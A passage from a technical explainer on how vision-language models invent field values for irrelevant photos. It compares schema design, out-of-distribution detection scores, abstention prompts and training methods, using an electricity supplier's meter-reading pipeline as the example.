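  "required": ["status", "reason", "serial_number", "reading", "unit"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

OpenAI's interface still requires all five fields, but four of them can now be null. The list of units includes null because the JSON Schema standard only accepts values on the list, although OpenAI's guide has an example of a nullable unit field whose list leaves null out.

For the dog, a model can now return:

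```json
{"status": "not_electricity_meter", "reason": "The photo shows a dog on a lawn.",
 "serial_number": null, "reading": null, "unit": null}
```

For a close-up of the display, it can keep what is legible:

```json
{"status": "partial", "reason": "The serial number is outside the frame.",
 "serial_number": null, "reading": 18213, "unit": "kWh"}
```

The status also determines which message the customer receives. The reasons are mainly for the supplier's staff, who can read them to see what people are sending.

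The status comes first because the model writes the fields in the order of the schema, and each value becomes part of the context for the next. Once the record contains "not_electricity_meter", null is the natural value for the reading. If the status came last, the model would choose it after writing a serial number and a reading of 12847, and "complete" would fit that text best. A reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains one user's invented invoice along these lines. Once the model has started on an invoice number, a fully completed invoice becomes the more plausible continuation. (The user had sent an empty input to GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's test console, and couldn't reproduce the problem through the programming interface.)

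This argument follows from how the models generate text, but there is little direct evidence of the effect's size. *DConstrain* (2026) found that forcing a fixed field order lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 72.7% in one model and from 81.6% to 37.3% in another. However, these were diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, so the result shows only that field order can matter a great deal. One prompt in *From Knowing to Abstaining* uses the same order as the new schema, with the model judging whether the picture contains enough evidence before it answers.

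Where the reason should go is less clear. A sentence such as "The photo shows a dog on a lawn" would make the status "not_electricity_meter" much more likely if the model wrote it first, whereas a reason written after the status can only justify a choice the model has already made. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) puts the explanation before the final answer in all its tests. The supplier could try both orders on the same photos, though the difference may be small for a model that reasons at length before it starts the record.

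The new schema allows the model to decline but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model like GPT-5.5 might use the new values nearly every time, while one like Sonnet 4.6 might return "complete" and a reading for the receipt. Results on one kind of input don't reliably predict results on another: Sonnet invented reactions to 90% of the posts but nothing for the support tickets. Fine-tuning only on clean meter photos could make the model less likely to decline, since every training record would have the status "complete". The supplier has to measure how often its own model uses the new values on its own photos.

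The schema also permits contradictory records, such as a status of "not_electricity_meter" next to a reading of 18452, and the open models in PhantomFill produced records much like that. The simplest protection is a rule in the supplier's software that discards all the values unless the status is "complete" or "partial". The forum reply suggests building the choice into the schema instead, with one form for a normal record and another for insufficient information. The grammar then prevents the model from mixing the two. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so it would have to go inside a field, such as "result".

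Finally, an escape value will lead the model to reject some good photos, and those customers will have to take another. When *Investigating Length Bias* added "None of the above" to questions that still included the right answer, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on birds fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. An escape value that led the model to reject every dog photo could still be a poor choice if the model also rejected one good meter photo in twenty, because the supplier receives far more photos of meters than of dogs.

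## Detecting irrelevant images before the answer is used

Even with a better schema, declining still depends on the same model that fills in the record. The supplier can add a separate check that rejects a bad photo before extraction, or at least before the record reaches the billing database. Checks that take little compute work well for photos that look very different from a meter, such as the dog photo. They work much less well for a photo of a gas meter, or for documents that look alike and differ mainly in what is printed on them.

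### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most gates compute a detection score S(x) from an image x, with higher values for images that look more like valid input. The gate accepts the image if S(x) is at least a threshold γ and rejects it otherwise. A higher threshold rejects more irrelevant images, such as receipts, but also more good meter photos.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two measures researchers usually report for how well a score separates valid images from unusable ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen valid image scores higher than a randomly chosen unusable one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

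The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is the share of unusable images that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of good ones. "Positive" here means accepted. Suppose the supplier has 1,000 good meter photos and 200 unusable images. If the threshold that accepts 950 of the good photos also accepts 30 of the unusable images, FPR95 is 15%. At that threshold, one customer in twenty with a good photo has to take another, which may already be too many.

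A detector can do well on AUROC but poorly on FPR95. In one test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification* (Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues, 2024), a detector had an AUROC of 0.90 but an FPR95 of 54%.

### Scores from a classifier

The oldest of these scores come from ordinary classifiers. Take the supplier's small classifier with two labels, "mechanical counter" and "digital display". For each label it computes a logit, a number of any size, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With K labels and logits z₁ to z_K, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

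S_MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, so a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) can help flag irrelevant ones. However, MSP can miss an irrelevant image because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. As a made-up example, suppose a good photo of a digital display gets logits of 9 and 4, and a receipt gets 3 and −2. The difference is 5 both times, so both images get an MSP of 0.993, although the receipt matches both labels much less closely.

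The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

S_energy(x) = T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a temperature, often set to 1. The good photo now scores 9.01 and the receipt 3.01, so a threshold of 6 would separate them. A simpler score, MaxLogit, is the largest logit, which is 9 for the photo and 3 for the receipt.

All three scores use only what the classifier learned in order to tell its labels apart. A classifier doesn't need to know what fur looks like to distinguish a counter from a display. Distance-based scores therefore go back a step, to the embedding h(x) that the classifier computes before the logits, and measure how far it lies from the embeddings of the training photos. The Mahalanobis score is

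S_M(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average embedding of the training photos with label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the embeddings vary around their averages. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where valid photos hardly vary. Suppose an embedding had just two independent numbers, brightness with a standard deviation of 4 and fur with a standard deviation of 0.5. A photo of a torchlit meter that differs from the average only in brightness, by 4 units, would have a squared distance of 1, while a photo of a dog that differs only in fur, also by 4 units, would have a squared distance of 64.

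Nearest-neighbour scores don't require the Mahalanobis score's assumption that the embeddings for each label form a single bell-shaped cloud. One version uses the cosine similarity between h(x) and the embedding of the kth most similar training photo, so with k = 10 a new photo passes only if at least ten photos in the archive are similar enough to it. The supplier could do this with its own archive and an off-the-shelf image encoder, without training anything. However, a customer's photo of a rare old meter might be rejected if the archive holds fewer than ten like it.

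### Comparing the photo with words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's later SigLIP let the supplier describe valid input in words. Both have an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share one space. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards, the cosine similarity between an image x and a text t measures how well they match:

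s(x, t) = I(x) · T(t) / (|I(x)| |T(t)|)

where I(x) and T(t) are the two embeddings.

CLIP can act as a classifier without further training. It compares the image with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the best match. Like any classifier with a fixed list, it then matches irrelevant images to one of the classes too, as Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out. Their survey describes Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), a score that addresses this using only the names of the accepted classes. It applies the idea of MSP to similarities:

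S_MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the image and the name of class i. This makes sense when there are many accepted classes. A photo of a forest matches a hundred dishes about equally badly, so no dish gets a large share.

The supplier has only one accepted class, "a photo of an electricity meter", so the sum has a single term and the score is exp(s/T) / exp(s/T) = 1 for every image, including the dog. A gate that uses this score would accept everything. It needs to use the raw similarity instead, or include some rejected classes in the sum.

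The table applies both options to invented similarities. The last column is the softmax share of "electricity meter" when "receipt" and "pet" are rejected classes and T is 0.05.

| Photo | "electricity meter" | "receipt" | "pet" | Share for the meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of the meter | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Meter with a dog beside it | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Gas meter | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
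| Garden fence | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Receipt | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

A gate that requires a raw similarity of at least 0.22 accepts both valid photos and the gas meter, and rejects the other three. Raw similarity has an AUROC of 7/8 on these six photos, because a valid photo outscores an unusable one in seven of the eight pairs. A gate that requires a share of at least 0.5 rejects the receipt and the dog by a much wider margin. But it accepts the fence, which resembles neither a receipt nor a pet, and rejects the valid photo with the dog in it.

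The supplier could add "gas meter" as a rejected class. If the sharp photo had a similarity of 0.27 to that phrase and the gas meter photo had 0.30, their shares would become 0.60 and 0.38. The gate could then narrowly separate them, but the sharp photo would be much closer to the threshold than before.

The shares also depend heavily on the temperature. With T = 1, the sharp photo would get 0.37 and the receipt 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject both. The supplier has to choose the threshold from the scores of its own test photos. SigLIP also needs a threshold chosen this way, although it is better suited to a gate with a single phrase because its training treats each pair of image and text as a separate yes-or-no decision. Words printed in an image can mislead similarity gates, because these models respond to text in a picture as well as to objects.

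### Choosing what to reject

An open-ended vocabulary leads Lin and colleagues to give up category-based definitions, but it helps here because the supplier can name any class it wants to reject. According to Xu and Ding, the first researchers to use CLIP for this purpose gave it labels related to the actual unusable images. Critics fairly objected to such benchmark results because nobody knows in advance what will arrive, but the supplier can look through last year's uploads to see what people send.

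Later methods produce the rejected classes automatically. NegLabel draws candidates from a large auxiliary collection and keeps those that differ enough in meaning from the accepted classes. This would probably give the supplier "receipt" and "pet", but it might well leave out "gas meter", the class the supplier most needs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, ask a VLM to propose the rejected classes. The VLM never judges the uploaded image. It only supplies labels, and CLIP does the scoring:

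S(x) = (largest share of an accepted class) − 0.25 × (largest share of a rejected class)

To find lookalikes, they show the VLM a typical picture of each accepted class (the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to the class average) and ask what could be confused with it. For the supplier, this would be a natural way to get "gas meter" and "water meter". The same prompt worked badly for images very different from the accepted classes, because the pictures kept the VLM's suggestions too close to those classes. For these, they have a language model propose a label, generate a picture of it with Stable Diffusion and show that picture to the VLM instead.

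They tested this second method with birds, cars, food and pets as the accepted classes, and pictures of nature, scenes and textures as the unusable images. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the unusable sets.

| Accepted classes | MCM | Largest raw similarity (MaxLogit) | Labels from a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 13.91% | 3.86% | 3.94% |
| Cars | 0.48% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Food | 2.95% | 1.93% | 1.12% |
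| Pets | 6.01% | 0.20% | 0.55% |
| Average | 5.84% | 1.59% | 1.43% |

The VLM's labels outperformed raw similarity by only 0.16 points on average, and raw similarity did better on birds and pets. Raw similarity needs no language model, image generator or rejected classes, so it's the sensible place for the supplier to start. The low error rates suggest that a photo of a dog shouldn't be hard to detect. They are weaker evidence about the receipt, because none of the unusable sets consisted of printed pages.

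### Documents that look alike

A receipt is easy for the supplier to detect because it looks nothing like a meter. An expense service that accepts receipts has a harder task, because the invoices and bank statements it gets by mistake are also pale pages covered in columns of print.

*A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gu, Ming and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why detection methods for photos may not work on documents. Documents lack descriptive captions and rarely contain natural objects. Much of their meaning lies in how the text is arranged on the page. The document collections available for pre-training are also less varied than photo collections.

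In their main experiment, the valid documents came from 12 of the 16 types in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The unusable ones included the other four types (letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations) and shop receipts from a separate collection. The table shows the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score before and after fine-tuning, in which the model was trained to sort documents into the 12 valid types.

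| Model | Receipts, before | Receipts, after | Other four types, before | Other four types, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image only) | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.486 | 0.850 |
| Swin (image only) | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.522 | 0.917 |
| ViT (image only) | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.504 | 0.894 |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.625 | 0.880 |
| Longformer (text only) | 0.650 | 0.863 | 0.551 | 0.872 |

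The image models picked out receipts almost perfectly without any training on the task. On other documents from the same source, they did no better than chance until fine-tuning taught them which differences matter, and more pre-training data hardly helped. The expense service would probably have the same problem with an invoice if it used a general-purpose image encoder.

Layout information also helped. After fine-tuning, AUROC on the four held-out types was 0.880 for RoBERTa, which uses only the words, and 0.940 for LayoutLM, which also uses their positions. The choice of score mattered even more. For LayoutLMv3, which adds the image, AUROC was 0.682 with MSP, 0.874 with energy and 0.941 with nearest neighbours.

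The receipts in this experiment differ from the tobacco scans in colour and origin as well as in type, so a detector could do well by recognising the source. Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, had already shown how much this can make a detector look better than it is. They trained or obtained six classifiers for all 16 document types in the tobacco scans, then collected 3,415 documents of other types, such as sheet music and court papers, and 1,002 documents of the same 16 types from other sources, most of them more recent.

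When the valid documents were tobacco scans, the AUROC of MSP and energy ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. It fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 when the valid documents came from the new sources, because the scores had largely been separating old scans from new files. Adding artificial scanner noise to the new documents made little difference, so their cleanliness alone doesn't explain the drop. In the easier test, with tobacco scans, energy beat MSP for four of the six classifiers and did slightly worse for the other two, so its theoretical advantage doesn't always hold in practice.

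The supplier would make an equivalent mistake if it tested the gate on good photos from its archive and unusable images from the web. The gate could then score well by recognising photos that look like those in the archive. When customers received a new model of meter, the gate might reject most of their photos of it.

Constantinou and colleagues tried to improve the embeddings rather than the score. They fine-tuned LayoutLMv3, then switched off random sets of its attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input. They selected the sets whose removal made held-out valid documents look most similar to the training documents, and averaged the resulting embeddings. On a collection of tobacco documents with advertisements as the unusable type, FPR95 was 47.1% for MSP, 15.5% for Mahalanobis distance alone and 7.1% for Mahalanobis distance with the averaged embeddings.

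The 54% cited earlier from their paper comes from a test on two collections, one of tobacco scans and one of clean financial PDFs. They trained on one and treated everything in the other as unusable. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 1.0% with one collection as the training set and 54.1% with the other, and their best variant reduced the higher figure to 30.2%. But both collections contain résumés and scientific papers, so some "unusable" documents were of a type the model had learned to accept. The test counted accepting them as an error, whereas an expense service wouldn't want to reject a receipt just because it came from a different scanner.

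Another approach is to use a VLM, which can read the word "Invoice" at the top of the page and can be prompted with any type of document. Fine-tuning the model on a few types might weaken that flexibility. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) tests this by leaving some document classes out of training and asking the model to recognise them afterwards.

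### Asking the model about the image

The simplest way to use the VLM as a detector is to instruct it to abstain. Wang and Nalisnick asked six models to classify pictures and allowed them to answer "unknown" when a picture fitted none of the categories. One test had 1,800 photos that belonged to ten everyday categories and 1,200 that didn't. The other had 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity), which the models had to label normal or abnormal, and 500 images of random lines.

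The instruction could change a model's answer. Without it, Qwen2.5 3B described a tangle of random lines as a regular heart rhythm with all the expected waves and labelled it normal. With it, the model replied that the image didn't resemble an ECG and answered "unknown".

Wang and Nalisnick report precision and recall. Precision depends on how many unusable images are in the test, so the table converts it into the share of valid images each model wrongly rejected.

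| Model | Photos: unusable caught | Photos: valid rejected | ECGs: unusable caught | ECGs: valid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76% | 1.9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 1.2% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99% | 1.6% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2.4% | 100% | 89% |

On everyday photos, adding one line to the prompt let the better models catch nearly all the irrelevant images with very little downside. On ECGs, GPT-4o-mini caught all the random lines but also rejected about 889 of the 1,000 real traces. Using a larger model didn't prevent this, since the largest Qwen model rejected far more valid traces than the two 7B models did.

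The wording of the ECG prompt may be part of the reason. It allowed "unknown" both for images that didn't look like an ECG and for those the model couldn't classify, so a model that recognised an ECG but couldn't tell whether it was normal was following the instruction when it declined. The supplier can avoid this confusion by keeping "not_electricity_meter" and "unreadable" as separate statuses, as its new schema does. It should also try several wordings, because Llama and Qwen 2 were sensitive to the instruction's phrasing.

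The same kind of instruction helped with photos that were merely noisy. As Wang and Nalisnick added noise, the models declined more often, and their accuracy on the photos they still classified was much higher than without the option to decline. The instruction barely helped with the ambiguous galaxy pictures described earlier.

Another option is to ask about relevance before extraction, in a separate request such as "Does this photo show an electricity meter? Answer yes or no." The extraction prompt presupposes a meter, whereas this question doesn't. It also gives declining a short, likely form, so the model no longer has to abandon a record to say that something is wrong. If the interface exposes token probabilities, the supplier can turn the answer into a score:

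S(x) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

and choose the threshold from its own photos instead of accepting whatever the model says. The extra request adds cost and delay to every upload, including the good ones.

### Confidence, agreement and hidden states

A gate can also use signals from the extraction itself. The supplier could add a field in which the model states its confidence from 0 to 100. But the model generates this number just as it generates the other values, and writes it in the context of a complete record. Wang and Nalisnick mention stated confidence as a possible addition to their instruction but didn't test it.

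Token probabilities need no extra field. To use made-up numbers, each digit of the serial number might get a probability of about 0.15 for the dog image, because no digit has much support. The whole eight-digit number would then get 0.15⁸, or less than one in a million. On a sharp meter photo, eight digits at 0.97 each give 0.78, so a gate could easily tell the two images apart. But the receipt has a clearly printed transaction number. Once the model starts to copy it, each digit might get 0.95, which gives 0.66 for the whole number, so the token probability would be high even though the value is in the wrong field.

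Constrained decoding complicates this further by rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens. Their sum before rescaling, Z, could be a useful score, because for the dog image it would probably be very low where the reading should start. Only a supplier that runs an open model or has an interface that exposes the original probabilities could use this score, and it would need testing.

Other scores depend on agreement between repeated answers. To measure semantic entropy, the model answers the same question several times and software groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is high when the answers spread over many groups. An invented meter reading should vary between attempts, but an invented unit such as "kWh" would be the same every time. High entropy also doesn't always mean the image is unusable, because a hard question about a valid image can produce varied answers too.

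Wang and Nalisnick turn the variation between repeated captions into a related score. A text encoder computes an embedding for each of 20 captions of the same image, and the score is

caption diversity = 1 − (average cosine similarity between pairs of captions)

Pictures that the models rejected as ambiguous had more diverse captions than those they classified. Caption diversity could therefore help with a blurred meter, but it isn't suited to finding irrelevant images, because a clear photo of a dog would probably get 20 captions that mention a dog on a lawn.

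Hidden-state probes, which Ben-Levi and colleagues used to study mirages, can also predict whether the image is valid from the activations just before the first token of the answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes at six layers of the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B model. The AUROC rose from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.83 at layer 24, then fell to 0.74 at layer 27, near the end of the model. The activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about whether the image fits the question, even though the model often answers anyway. A supplier can use a probe only if it has access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models.

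### Ten checks on the same model

Ahmed and colleagues also compared eight detectors and two prompts on that model, using 500 questions with their valid images and 1,500 pairings of a question with an invalid image. They set each detector's threshold on a separate group of questions, aiming for a false abstention rate of about 29%, so the high false abstention rates in the table are partly due to that target. The mirage rates come from the image-aware judge, which tends to overcount. The table omits two weak agreement scores.

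| Check | AUROC | Mirages on invalid images | False abstention on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| SigLIP similarity | 0.921 | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.853 | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.853 | 5.4% | 38.2% |
| Uncertainty under perturbation | 0.651 | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.604 | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Agreement between two prompts | 0.589 | 26.5% | 38.2% |
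| Instruction to abstain | – | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Relevance question first | – | 0.8% | 71.4% |

The relevance question almost eliminated mirages, but it also rejected 71.4% of the valid images. The instruction to abstain was less extreme, but it still rejected more valid images than SigLIP did, for a slightly worse result. These two rows probably understate how well prompting would work for the supplier. Many of the questions were about X-rays and tissue slides, where a small model may well treat a valid image as insufficient. Checking whether a photo shows an electricity meter is much easier, and current models are far stronger than the one tested.

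The agreement scores were only a little better than chance at separating valid images from invalid ones, which fits the reasoning about "kWh" and hard questions. The eight detectors didn't include stated confidence or token probability.

The hidden-state probe left slightly fewer mirages than SigLIP but far exceeded its target for false abstention. Ahmed and colleagues also made a detector from Ben-Levi and colleagues' method by retraining its probe to predict whether the image was valid. As scored by the text-only judge, this detector cut the mirage rate from 74.1% to 13.1%, with false abstention at 26.8%. These figures are not in the table because that judge counts mirages differently.

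SigLIP did best overall and is the easiest to use, because it needs neither training nor access to the VLM. Its threshold can be much more lenient than the one in the table. With false abstention held to 5% at most, the mirage rate was 12.8%. Allowing 10% lowered it to 10.0%, and allowing 20% lowered it to 7.0%. Most of the benefit is therefore available at the 5% limit, and each further reduction means rejecting many more good images. These thresholds came from the test questions themselves, so the figures are a little optimistic.

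The same gate also worked with other models. With a fixed SigLIP threshold, the ten released models compared earlier produced mirages for only 5.6% to 8.3% of the invalid images, and false abstention ranged from 24.9% to 34.7%. Similar results across models are expected, since the score depends only on the image and the question. But a gate can only discard answers, including correct ones, which is one reason to consider training the model to decline instead.

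SigLIP's performance depended mostly on the kind of invalid image. Its AUROC was 0.992 for black images, 0.964 for images from another domain (like the dog) and 0.808 for wrong images from the same domain (like the gas meter). The supplier doesn't need SigLIP to detect a black frame, because a few lines of code can check whether all the pixels are nearly the same.

Screening images is also easier for the supplier than it was in this test. Ahmed and colleagues compared each image with its own question and applied a single threshold to charts, slides and video frames. The supplier sends the same prompt with every image, so it can tune one phrase and one threshold to meters.

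Asking the VLM whether the photo is relevant is most likely to help with the gas meter, because a good VLM can read the small "m³" next to the digits, while the similarity score summarises the whole picture. The supplier could run a lenient similarity gate first and ask the relevance question only about photos that pass. But each check produces some false abstentions. If the gate alone would wrongly reject 3% of good photos and the question alone 4%, together they would reject between 4% and 7%, depending on how often they fail on the same photos.

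## Training models to decline

Training, unlike a gate, changes the model itself so it can read a good meter photo and decline a receipt. A few thousand examples are enough to make small open models decline most invalid images, partly because these models already carry a signal that evidence is missing. It is harder to stop them from declining good images as well.

### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

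*From Knowing to Abstaining* compares how models respond to a question with how they respond when asked whether the image can answer it. Its test set, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of which lack the evidence needed to answer. These cases are closer to a meter photo with the serial number out of frame than to an unrelated photo, such as one of a dog.

In older tests, the wording of a question often contains clues to whether it can be answered. In the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues, a classifier given only the question and the answer options could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy. The VAD-R researchers therefore used such a classifier to remove questions with predictable labels. A VLM then checked the 4,066 remaining unanswerable questions against their photos and passed only 926. On the finished set, a text-only classifier scored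 48%, no better than guessing.

The table shows averages for eight open models and three closed ones.

| Result | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised when asked to judge | 78.0% | 94.9% |
| Answerable questions declined when asked directly | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Answerable questions rejected when asked to judge | 22.8% | 31.6% |

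The models recognised most of the gaps when asked about them, but they also rejected many good questions. The relevance question that Ahmed and colleagues tested had the same drawback.

The researchers then looked for the signal inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They took the hidden state h just before the model's first output token, and computed

z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here d is the direction from the average state for unanswerable questions to the average for answerable ones, c is the midpoint between the two averages, and σ sets the scale. A positive z puts a question on the answerable side. At layer 31, a d computed from prompts that asked for a judgement gave an AUROC of 0.90 on states from prompts that simply asked the question, almost as high as the 0.92 on the judgement prompts. The model therefore computes much the same signal for both kinds of prompt, even though it rarely declines when simply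 asked the question.

This correlation doesn't prove that the model could use the signal unaided. Still, filtering the questions makes it unlikely that the signal is just a reaction to their wording.

### Making the model commit to a decision first

Rep2Act, the training method in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trains the model to begin with a one-letter decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. The model then writes its reasoning, followed by an answer or an explanation of what is missing. The "status" field in the supplier's new schema plays a similar role to the one-letter decision.

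Ordinary training on such outputs raises the probability of the right letter, and Rep2Act adds three further penalties. The first trains a small classifier to predict the letter from the hidden states of the layers that separate the two kinds of question best. The second applies to the model's own scores for the two letters, v_A and v_U:

penalty = max(0, γ − s(v_A − v_U))

where s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The penalty disappears only when the right letter leads by at least γ. If γ were 2 and U led by 1 on an unanswerable question, the penalty would be 1.

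The third penalty discourages outputs that contradict the model's decision, such as a status of "not_electricity_meter" followed by a reading. During training, the model processes the correct reasoning and answer twice, once after the right letter and once after the wrong one. The penalty applies unless the text is sufficiently more probable after the right letter. When the trained model is in use, software averages the classifier's probability for A with the model's own and inserts A if the average is at least 0.5.

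On VAD-R, the share of questions where the 3B model chose correctly between answering and declining rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. For the 7B model, it rose from 59.3% to 88.7%. This measure doesn't check whether the answers are right. Without the second and third penalties, the 3B model reached only 73.0%. With just one of the two, it reached about 78%, so they work best together. Accuracy on three ordinary image benchmarks fell by at most 0.64 points.

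The method transferred poorly to other kinds of unanswerable question. On two outside test sets, TUBench and UNK-VQA, the trained 3B model scored 56.8% and 55.4%, only 3.6 and 4.7 points better than before training. The supplier therefore can't rely on a model trained on a different set of unanswerable questions to recognise a gas meter.

A model can also be right to decline but give the wrong reason. One method in the comparison made the right decision on 81% of the VAD-R questions, but only 26% of its responses had correct content. It began each refusal with a fixed phrase and had an untrained model complete the explanation. If the supplier's model gave the wrong reason, a customer with a gas meter could get advice about glare.

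### Adding an alignment signal to a frozen model

Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, leave all the VLM's weights unchanged and give it one extra input. They compute it with Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP that is better at distinguishing similarly worded texts. As before, I(x) is the embedding of the image and T(t) is the embedding of the question. CLIP-UP multiplies them entry by entry:

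u = I(x) ⊙ T(t)

The entries of u add up to the similarity score that a gate would use, but they contain more information than their sum. For example, (0.3, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both add up to 0.3. A single trained layer converts u into one extra embedding, which the language model receives alongside the image and the text. For multiple-choice questions, CLIP-UP computes a separate u for the question combined with each option and joins them.

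The training target for an unanswerable question is "I cannot answer." The multiple-choice training set has only 699 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, and training LLaVA-1.5-7B on it took 23 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices that adjust the model's existing weights, and feeds u into them too.

The table shows results from the supplement to *CLIP-UP* for InternVL3-8B on the wrong-image questions in the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues. The last column is the share of pairs in which the model both answered the valid question and declined its wrong-image counterpart.

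| Method | Valid: correct | Wrong image: declined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer with a letter | 88.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No instruction | 86.8% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| Told that it may decline | 86.5% | 88.2% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 86.8% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| CLIP-UP, extra embedding only | 84.0% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| CLIP-UP with adapters | 87.1% | 94.1% | 82.0% |

An instruction alone produced much of the improvement. The stronger model, Ovis2-16B, scored 81.5% in the last column with the instruction, 82.9% with CLIP-UP and adapters, and 83.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. The instruction described the kind of mismatch in advance, which is often impossible in practice but easy for the supplier. The clues in this benchmark's wording may also have helped the trained models.

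The extra embedding helps even when it carries no information about the input. Vardi and colleagues replaced u with a single learned embedding that stayed the same for every input. With this constant, LLaVA-1.5-7B handled both members of a pair correctly 45.3% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's three kinds of unanswerable question, compared with 51.2% for the full method and 4.9% for the original model without special instructions. Most of the gain therefore came from prompting the model to use what it could already detect, which agrees with the evidence from hidden states. Replacing Structure-CLIP with ordinary CLIP gave 39.0%, which was worse than using the constant.

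Results are more mixed on open-ended questions, which are closer to the supplier's task. CLIP-UP with adapters raised InternVL3-8B's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 14.8% to 67.0%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 69.8% to 66.1%. Without adapters, CLIP-UP cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.4% to 39.7%.

The supplier always sends the same prompt, so T(t) would never change and u would depend only on the photo. CLIP-UP would then work much like a similarity gate, except that the model could weigh the score against what it reads in the photo. This could help with a gas meter if the model reads the "m³".

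### Training on the inputs that were missing

Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages largely to a gap in the training data, and their recipe, TIDE, fills that gap. It has two stages.

The first stage trains only the projector to match each question with the right image. The model receives one question and five candidates, which are its valid image, a wrong image from the same domain, one from another domain, and the valid images of two other questions. Each candidate gets a similarity score s, and the penalty is

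−log [exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / 0.2)]

where s₀ is the score of the valid image. To use made-up scores, suppose a meter photo gets 0.6, a gas meter 0.5, a dog 0.1 and the other two images 0.3 each. The meter photo's share is then 47% and the penalty 0.76. If training lowers the gas meter's score to 0.2, the share rises to 60% and the penalty falls to 0.51. A model that ignored the images would give all five the same score and could never get below log 5, or 1.61.

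This stage rewards telling images apart, but it never shows the model what to write when the image is wrong. The second stage does that. It presents each of 3,000 training questions four times, which makes 12,000 examples:

| Image | Target |
|---|---|
| The valid image | The correct answer |
| A black image | A sentence saying that the image is blank |
| A wrong image from the same domain | A sentence saying that it doesn't show what the question asks about |
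| An image from another domain | The same sentence |

The loss is the average of the four penalties:

L = ¼ [−log p(answer | valid) − log p(decline | black) − log p(decline | same domain) − log p(decline | other domain)]

Training updates only low-rank adapters in the language model. Running 800 steps took about 27 minutes on a workstation graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

The second stage seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in mirages. In one run with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate was 6.1% after the second stage alone and 6.0% after both stages, with lower accuracy on valid images after both. The first stage alone raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6% on the main test, and running it after the second stage brought back most of the mirages on wrong images. On the MMStar questions, though, the two stages together did somewhat better than the second alone (5.2% against 7.3%).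 Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the second stage alone on the other models.

The first stage also suits the supplier poorly. The supplier uses the same prompt for every upload, so the valid images from "other questions" would be photos of other customers' meters, and the penalty would push the model away from good photos.

### How far the mirages fell

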